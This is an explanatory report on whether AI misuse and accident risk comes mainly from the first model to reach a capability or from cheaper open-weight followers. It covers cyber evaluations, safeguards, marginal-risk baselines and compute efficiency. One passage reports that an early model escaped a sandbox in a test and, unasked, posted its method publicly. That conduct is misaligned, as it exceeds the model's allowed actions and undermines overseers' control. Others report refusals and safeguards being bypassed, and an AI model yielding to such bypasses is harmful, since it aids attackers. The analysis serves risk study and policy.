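# Does the risk of an AI capability come mainly from the first model to reach it or from the cheaper models that follow?

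## How an AI capability first appears and then spreads

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text. Current models write software, search the web and carry out long tasks with little human help. Developers discover many of a new model's abilities only by testing it, and some of those abilities are dangerous as well as useful. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a web browser can help an engineer fix it or an attacker exploit it.

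An AI capability usually appears first in a large, expensive model that one company runs on its own computers. Other companies then train models that can do the same thing, the cost falls, and some developer publishes a model with the capability that anyone can download. This takes months rather than years. As the capability spreads, more people can use it and fewer of the original protections still work.

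### Capability levels, first instances and followers

Showing that one model has caught up with another requires measuring both against the same capability level, which is a stated degree of ability at a kind of task, fixed by a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated attack on a company's computer network called "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the attack as having 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which would take a human about 20 hours. Finishing all 32 steps without human help is one capability level. This level is modest in one respect, because the simulated network has no active defenders and the test does not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

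The first instance is the first model known to reach a given capability level. For "The Last Ones", it was Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A follower is a later model that reaches the same level, whoever made it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a follower within weeks, finishing in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 itself and matched Mythos Preview's ability, so the common description of followers as "copies" can mislead.

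Whether a model counts as a follower depends on how the capability level is defined. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts but reached only step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 is therefore a follower if the level is "can finish at least once in ten attempts", but not if it is "finishes more often than not".

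A model is first only at a particular level of capability. While other models were catching up on "The Last Ones", a newer version of Mythos Preview finished a second AISI simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that no model had done that before.

### Closed and open-weight models

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

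The developer of a closed model, such as Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several benefits of open release: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a special task, pay only for computing, and do safety research that requires access to the weights.

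### Four stages of spread

An AI capability moves from a company's laboratory to an ordinary laptop in four stages. In the table, "safeguards" means measures that stop or detect misuse of the model itself.

| Stage | Who can use the capability | Safeguards that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and invited testers | Access controls and internal monitoring; the developer can switch the model off |
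| Restricted or monitored service | Vetted partners, then a wider public | Monitoring, blocking, account bans; the developer can withdraw the model |
| Open-weight follower | Anyone who owns or rents server hardware | Trained refusals, which users can often remove |
| Small model on ordinary hardware | Anyone with a good laptop or gaming computer | Trained refusals, again removable |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Before that, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, the first time it had done so, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Outsiders cannot misuse a model at this stage unless they steal it or an insider helps them, but the model's own actions can still cause trouble. In one test, a simulated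 user told an early version to break out of a locked-down computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several publicly reachable websites without being asked.

Anthropic offered the model as a restricted service instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All were to use the model for defence. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply and qualify.

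The safeguards at this second stage depend on every request passing through the developer's computers. Anthropic used classifiers, which are automatic detectors, to watch for three kinds of request:

- prohibited uses, such as writing a computer worm, where an innocent purpose is very rare;
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw), which defenders sometimes need to do;
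- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws, which are mostly harmless.

Anthropic monitored these requests from its vetted partners but did not block them. For models on general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and, in most cases, the high-risk ones. If someone finds a way around the restrictions, the developer can fix the gap, close the account or withdraw the model.

Models do not always pass through the stages in order, because a leak or theft can quickly turn a restricted model into something close to an open-weight one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers on request.

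More often the third stage begins when a different developer publishes a follower. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it judged the model too capable at finding and exploiting security flaws to release them immediately. During that time, it tested the model's safety controls and gave selected security partners early access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company also conceded it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

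A developer that publishes a model's weights can later take the file off its own page, but every earlier download stays on somebody else's disk, and that person can pass it on. A downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer has no log to read and no account to close, and improved safeguards reach only the users who choose to install them. *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, showed 410,074 downloads in a single month and 37 compressed versions posted by other people. The number of downloads is not the number of people, but it gives an idea of how many copies a recall would have to find. Permanence also appeals to legitimate users, who can build a product on the model knowing that no supplier will change it or take it away.

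Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and an open-weight model keeps that training when someone downloads it. But a person who has the weights can often train the refusals away, and does not always need to. When AISI tested V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI's experience with other open-weight models suggests a similar conclusion.

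Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but its 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a personal computer has. A user without a suitable server has to rent one or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company can monitor its own customers, but a customer who doesn't want to be monitored can switch to another host.

At the fourth stage, this hurdle disappears too. One reason is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. Even at two bits per parameter, though, GLM-5.3 would need about 188 gigabytes, and the largest MacBook Pro has 128. The other reason is that small models have improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model that would run on such a laptop scored 10 in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. The laptop's memory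 did not grow in that time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar pattern in 2025 for a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so their scores may overstate their abilities.

The evidence on small models' ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from easier tasks than "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2, the full-sized predecessor of GLM-5.3, reached only step 11 on average. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) tested small open-weight models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. With carefully arranged prompts, the models carried out more sophisticated chains of attack.

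Once a developer's safeguards are gone, only measures outside the model remain. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Developers' safeguards act on the first two steps. At the later steps, society can still deter attackers with the threat of punishment, detect intrusions before they succeed, and repair damaged systems quickly, all without controlling who has the model.

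### The question, and why it matters for law

Most of the risk from a dangerous capability could come from the first model to reach it, or from the cheaper models that follow.

One approach is to control the first model with a capability, because nobody knows quite what such a system will do before it exists. Only one company has that model at first, and governments can find and question that company.

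The other approach is to worry about the cheaper models that follow, especially open-weight ones, because anyone can use them and they can't be recalled once released. Their users include people no company would knowingly accept as customers.

Z.ai put temporary limits on GLM-5.3, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept lasting limits on their most capable systems. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the release lent credibility both to people who think the weights of such models are too dangerous to publish and to those who disagree.

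The answer matters to lawmakers because the size of a model's training run is one of the easiest things to write into a rule. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. For example, if a law required safety tests for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, this model would be exempt.

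The compute needed for a given AI capability falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses a simple model to describe how the capability spreads as a result. The developer with the largest budget reaches it first. As training methods and chips improve, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, and by then the first developer has moved on to something stronger. A compute threshold therefore tends to cover the first model with a capability and miss the later ones. For example, if the first model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a follower later needs only a fifth as much, the follower can do the same things with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a threshold set between those two figures would not cover it.

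Post-training makes the count even harder. After the first, general training run, a developer trains the model further, for instance by letting it practise a kind of task and rewarding success. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same general run, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. A rule that counted only the general run would treat the two models the same.

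Lawmakers could lower the threshold or tie duties to the capability level. Either change would cover more of the models that follow, but also a growing number of developers. By 2024, Bernardi and colleagues note, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. They expect that rules tied to a fixed level of capability would reach ever smaller actors, perhaps one day individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Rules that apply only to the most capable models of the day may remain workable for longer. A first-instance rule is one that in practice binds only the first models to reach a capability level. Such a rule leaves small developers alone, but it covers most of the risk only if those first models carry most of it.

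## What it means for one model to carry most of the risk

To say that one model carries most of the risk can mean any of three things:

- Share of harm: most of the damage comes about through that model, because attackers use it or because it goes wrong by itself.
- Marginal risk: releasing that model adds most of the risk, compared with what existing models and tools already allow.
- Preventable harm: a measure aimed at that model, such as a delay or better safeguards, would avert most of the damage.

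A model's share in a harm can differ from its marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, borrow an example from liability law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. All five mines exposed the worker, so each has a share in the harm. But the other four would have caused the cancer anyway, so the marginal risk from any one mine is zero, and precautions at a single mine would have prevented nothing. Some courts would still hold every mine liable.

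Arguments about AI often concern only one of the three. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting the most capable models gains a few months at most, so governments should focus on making society more resilient. That claim is about preventable harm, and it could be true even if the first model were extremely dangerous during those months.

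### A simple account of expected harm

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, which depends on how likely an outcome is and how bad it is. On this definition, a model's risk changes with the conditions in which people use it, so two models at the same capability level can carry very different risks.

For misuse, a simple way to estimate the harm in a given period is:

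expected successes = months × attempts per month × share that get past safeguards × share that succeed against current defences

"Defences" here means everything outside the model, such as patched software or, for biological weapons, companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. To compare the first model with its followers, one works out the figure twice, for the months before an open-weight follower arrives and for the months after. Accidents need a separate term, since they do not depend on anyone attempting an attack:

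expected accident harm = chance of an accident × size of the accident

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine detailed models of roughly this form, covering attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage. The models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They also break an attack into steps that must all succeed, so modest help at every step can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. For an attack with seven steps, raising each step's success rate from 70% to 80% raises the overall success rate from about 8% to about 21%.

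Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their risk models. They assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities, because people still get around the safeguards of even the leading closed models. They suggest adding a term for access as safeguards improve. Comparing the first model to reach a capability with the open-weight models that follow requires that term now, because safeguards are one of the main differences between them.

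### A worked example

Suppose a closed model is the first to reach some dangerous capability level, an open-weight model reaches it six months later, and attackers then switch to the open-weight model. The six-month gap is illustrative, not a measurement of real models.

In the first six months, attackers make 1,000 attempts a month. The developer's safeguards let 5% of them through, and 20% of those succeed against current defences. That gives 6 × 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 60 successes.

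The later period lasts 24 months. Attackers make only 400 attempts a month, but no safeguards block them. Defences have improved, so only 10% succeed. That gives 24 × 400 × 1 × 0.10 = 960 successful attempts. The first model's share of the harm is 60 out of 1,020, or about 6%.

A 10% chance of an accident at the first developer that does as much damage as 10,000 successful attacks would add 1,000 to the first model's expected harm. The first model would then account for 1,060 of the total 2,020, or about 52%.

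The result is sensitive to several of the inputs:

| Assumption | First model | Followers | First model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only, as above | 60 | 960 | 6% |
| Later period lasts 48 months | 60 | 1,920 | 3% |
| Later defences stop 99% of attempts | 60 | 96 | 38% |
| First model's safeguards stop nothing | 1,200 | 960 | 56% |
| 1% chance of the accident at the first developer | 160 | 960 | 14% |
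| 10% chance of the accident at the first developer | 1,060 | 960 | 52% |
| 10% chance at the first developer and at each of two later ones | 1,060 | 2,960 | 26% |

If accidents are excluded, the models that follow account for most of the risk, mainly because the first model has safeguards and the later period is longer. If attackers could get past the first model's safeguards every time, as Murray and colleagues assume, the first model would account for more than half of the misuse.

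Accident risk supports the view that the first model is the main danger only if an accident is more likely, or worse, at the first developer than at later ones. If every developer that reaches the capability level runs the same risk of an accident, each follower adds as much risk as the first did. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk.

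The 52% figure also averages two very different outcomes. The first model causes 6% of the harm if there is no accident, which happens nine times out of ten, and about 91% if there is one. A government might reasonably care more about the one-in-ten case than about the average. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some amount.

Finally, the example compares the first model with all of its followers combined. If attackers spread the 960 later successes evenly over twenty open-weight models, the followers together would still account for most of the harm, but each would account for 48 successes, fewer than the first model's 60.

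### A first model that teaches its followers

The three meanings differ most clearly when the first model helps others to catch up. This can happen through distillation, in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

Suppose that in the worked example, leaving out accidents, the follower's developer needed only six months because it could train on the first model's answers, and would otherwise have needed 18. If the first developer had kept its model entirely private, there would have been no misuse for 18 months, followed by 12 months at 40 successes a month. The total over the same 30 months would have been 480 successes instead of 1,020.

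The first model's share of the harm is still only 6%, since attackers used it for 60 successes. Its marginal risk is far larger, because releasing it added 540 successes, or 53% of the total. Keeping the model private would avert all 540. Filters that halved the number of harmful requests getting through would avert only 30, or 3%, if the follower's developer could still learn what it needed from harmless-looking questions.

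A measure can also prevent harm done entirely through other models. Suppose defenders got early access to the first model and used it to fix enough flaws to cut attackers' later success rate from 10% to 5%. That would prevent 480 successful attacks, or 47% of the total, even though none of them would have used the first model. Defenders may not be able to work that fast.

Knowing which models criminals used would therefore not settle which models the law should cover. A record of misuse measures each model's share of the harm, but lawmakers mostly need to know how much harm can be prevented. That also depends on how the later models came to exist and on what defenders did before those models appeared.

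### Which inputs are known

The length of the first period is the easiest input to measure, because models have release dates and independent testers can run the same test on each. There is also good evidence that safeguards on open-weight models do little against a determined user. For closed models, testers can measure how often their own attacks get past the safeguards, but real attackers may succeed at a different rate.

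The number of attempts is closer to a guess, because a closed model's developer can count only the misuse it detects, and nobody can count the misuse of downloaded models.

The uncertainty is wide even for ordinary cybercrime. One risk model by Murray and colleagues covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Before adding any effect of AI, the researchers had to estimate how many such groups there are. They started with a rough estimate of 700 ransomware gangs of all kinds, reduced it using a series of assumed percentages, and arrived at 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

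They then estimated how many attacks each group attempts in a year. They got 150 from the group's working hours, 350 from its past successes, and 400 from the income it would need to stay motivated. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying the central figures gives 2,000 attempts a year, while the two low figures give 75 and the two high ones give 20,000.

Success rates are just as hard to estimate, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Estimating the effect of AI requires further judgement. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate it for the ransomware model, and also had a language model simulate five experts. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers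 to make decisions.

The worked example treats every success as equally damaging, but a few attacks do far more damage than the rest. If the most skilled attackers use the first model while it is new, its 60 successes could matter more than they do in the example.

The chance of a serious accident is the least certain input. Most kinds of crime have a historical rate to start from, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no such baseline. In the worked example, raising the guess for this chance from 1% to 10% increases the first model's share of the risk from 14% to 52%, so two people who agree on everything about misuse can still disagree about whether the first model carries most of the risk.

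### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked about the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning how much they add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already pose. A model that can describe a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

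They proposed that anyone assessing a release should identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence of what risk the open model adds. Assessors should also consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left out at least part of this.

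Using this method, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, since attackers already had free tools for that and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had already caused clear harm there. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, long before any model could take over a simulated company network by itself, and they expected such risks to change as models improved. They also warned that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

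By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of open release in this way. One practical reason is that a difference in risk is usually easier to measure than the total, as Williams and colleagues point out.

Measuring how much risk a model adds requires a baseline, and there are several possible ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used.

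How much risk OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b added depends on what it is compared with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so the release added very little compared with them. But the best models on the test were within five points of a human expert's estimated score, so the change was large compared with a world without such models.

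The choice of baseline can even decide whether the first model or its followers appear to carry most of the marginal risk:

- If the baseline is the most capable model anywhere, the first model adds nearly everything, and a follower that only matches it adds nearly nothing.
- If the baseline is what an attacker can actually use, the first open-weight follower adds a great deal. In the worked example, it raises the number of successes from 10 a month to 40. A second open-weight follower might add very little.
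- If the baseline is the technology of 2023, every model at the level gets the blame for what it makes possible, and the separate amounts can add up to more than the total harm.

The second baseline is the most useful for deciding which model carries the risk, because it accounts for safeguards as well as ability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which supports marginal risk analysis, says that an open model adds little risk if it repeats capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". A capability that exists only behind a closed model's safeguards may be neither cheap nor accessible. The framework also accepts that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm follows, since people can modify the model later.

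Each additional developer can also add less marginal risk than the one before, even when all are equally dangerous. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI determines the outcome and has a 90% chance of being unsafe. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third to 89.28%.

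The third developer therefore adds only 2.88 percentage points of risk. But the three are identical, so removing any one of them would lower the risk by only 2.88 points, and those three reductions add up to less than a tenth of the total risk. A developer's small marginal risk does not show that its share of the harm is small.

### Many small steps

A baseline that moves with each release creates a different problem. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises expected harm by less than 10% compared with the models already available. Twenty releases in a row each raise it by 5%. All of them pass, but expected harm ends up about 2.65 times its starting level, and each release caused only a small part of the increase.

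Several authors compare a gradual build-up of risk to water heating so slowly that a frog in it doesn't notice. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound into a substantial one even if each looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge each open-weight release against the previous one. *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can stay under any limit on the size of each increase by making smaller increases, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month together add about 10% a month.

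Companies have written this kind of comparison into their own rules. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Under its framework, OpenAI could relax safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards stayed stronger than the competitor's. Meta's highest risk category covered a model only if a given catastrophe would not occur without it. Read literally, that category would exclude two models if each could make the same catastrophe possible on its own.

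These rules have some merit, because refusing to help with an attack may achieve little if anyone can download another model that will. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. It does not hold for accidents, because more people using unsafe models means more accidents.

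One alternative is to limit total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. *CENTRY* proposes a risk budget that sets a limit for each component of a system's risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers name their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

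A limit on total harm would stop the slow build-up, but someone would have to measure that harm, and the measurement would be uncertain. The limit also wouldn't settle whose model to restrict. The release that exceeds it may have added very little, while the models that account for most of the total are already on other people's computers.

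## Why matching a capability gets cheaper

Other models catch up with the first partly because a model that is expensive to train one year is cheaper to train the next. In 2017, training a program to label pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021, it cost $5. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown begin with this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and work out how falling costs affect developers with different budgets.

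### The access effect and the performance effect

In their model, money buys computation and computation buys performance. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. If a developer spends i dollars on training compute and gets b operations for it, the performance p of the resulting model is:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

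The function f_h depends on the chips available and f_a on the training methods, and both chips and methods improve over time. The amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better training methods halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper to reach, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also let developers get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

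The company that spends the most is usually the first to reach a new capability, because at any given time a larger budget buys more performance. Better chips and methods later let smaller companies afford the same capability, but they also improve the large company's models, so it stays ahead.

Pilz, Heim and Brown base their hopes for defence on this lead. A company could use its stronger model to find software flaws before anyone exploits them with a weaker one, and it could also run many more copies. They don't expect this to work in every case. Even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model. The lead also shrinks when performance nears a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. For capabilities that strongly favour attackers, they want governments to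 prepare ways to restrict the spread of those capabilities.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use "critical period" to mean the time before others can reproduce a capability. They conclude that if the most severe risks come from the most capable models, overseeing the largest developers can address those risks "at least for a time".

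The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that nobody can use an AI model they did not train. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, because the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and increasingly keep their methods secret. In 2019 OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost no such detail about GPT-4. The third assumption understates how fast capabilities spread, because developers can publish an AI model's weights and thieves can steal them.

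The developer that spends the most may not be the first to reach a capability in every field. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

### How much a few months save

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of k every year, then after t years a follower needs:

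C(t) = C₀ / k^t

where C₀ is the training compute of the first model. For years the usual estimate of k was about 3. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ FLOP after log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years.

Open-weight models have been catching up much sooner than that. AISI estimated their lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, and Epoch AI measured an average of four months on general ability. With k = 3, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3^(4/12), or 1.4, in four months and by a factor of 1.9 in seven, so a follower would still need between 53% and 69% of the first model's compute. If the compute a dollar buys also doubles every two years, the cost in dollars falls slightly more, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

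Yet many followers have far less to spend than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. R1 came close to o1 on some tests about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Better efficiency alone could explain a tenfold reduction in compute over four months only if k were 1,000.

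### Newer estimates of the yearly saving

The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the first, general training run. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at about 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

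| Yearly factor k | Basis | Time for a tenfold fall | Saving after 4 months | Saving after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of both ranges | 3.3 years | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 3 | Older estimate | 2.1 years | 1.4× | 1.9× |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 12 months | 2.2× | 3.8× |
| 20 | MIRI's overall estimate | 9 months | 2.7× | 5.7× |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 3.7× | 9.8× |
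| 200 | High end of MIRI's range | 5 months | 5.8× | 22× |

At either central estimate, the compute needed to match a capability falls by less than a factor of ten in a few months. A follower with a tenth of the compute could catch up in seven months only if the true value is near the top of the ranges.

The ranges are wide because there is little data. A common method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure how fast the required compute falls. Few models have both a trustworthy compute estimate and comparable test scores, so one unusual model can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the required compute would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

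MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. The results ranged from about 2 times a year at one level to about 30,000 at another, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57, the basis for the title's figure. One reader objected in the comments that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which made later models look efficient. Removing both lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. The reader also raised an objection that is harder to test, that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, which would make the fall in compute look larger than it is.

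MIRI's figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This is the right measure for predicting later models, but it includes gains from distillation and post-training. A catch-up rate of 20 therefore doesn't show that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed twentyfold.

All these estimates may also be out of date. OpenAI has published figures on how well 13 of its models, before post-training, predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better methods can both reduce this error, so the figure does not directly give a new k. If OpenAI's gains come from methods it keeps secret, they could even lengthen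 the lag.

### Followers' budgets and borrowed methods

The formula gives the amount of compute a follower needs, but the amount a follower has is growing too. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI finds that open-weight developers have fallen further behind in training compute, though not dramatically.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute that the first model took, and its compute budget grows fourfold a year. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year (k = 3), the follower has enough after 11 months, compared with 25 months if its budget stayed the same. With k = 10, it has enough after seven and a half months instead of twelve. On these assumptions, growing budgets explain much of the speed at which followers catch up, even without copying.

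Followers also save money by using methods that others have already paid to discover. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute.

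Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much developers could gain from public knowledge alone. They trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, with different combinations of the public datasets and published training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is slower progress than the estimates above, though the experiment left out post-training and large models.

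Borrowing methods helps followers catch up less than one might expect, because leaders can borrow too. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek publish many of their techniques, and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions. A follower that learned every secret of a new model on release day would still have to train its own, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

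### Distillation

Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind, because a student model does not have to learn by trial and error what its teacher already does well.

The saving can be very large for a narrow task. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's language ability and took about 3% of the compute. Such figures include only the compute used to train the student, since someone else has already trained the teacher.

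DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 97% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 72% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 62%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA. Distillation evidently transfers some abilities better than others, and a very small model loses a lot.

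Distillation does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably gives developers with less compute a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, but probably not a tenfold one. The evidence is patchy, and a leading developer can reduce the saving by not releasing its best model to the public.

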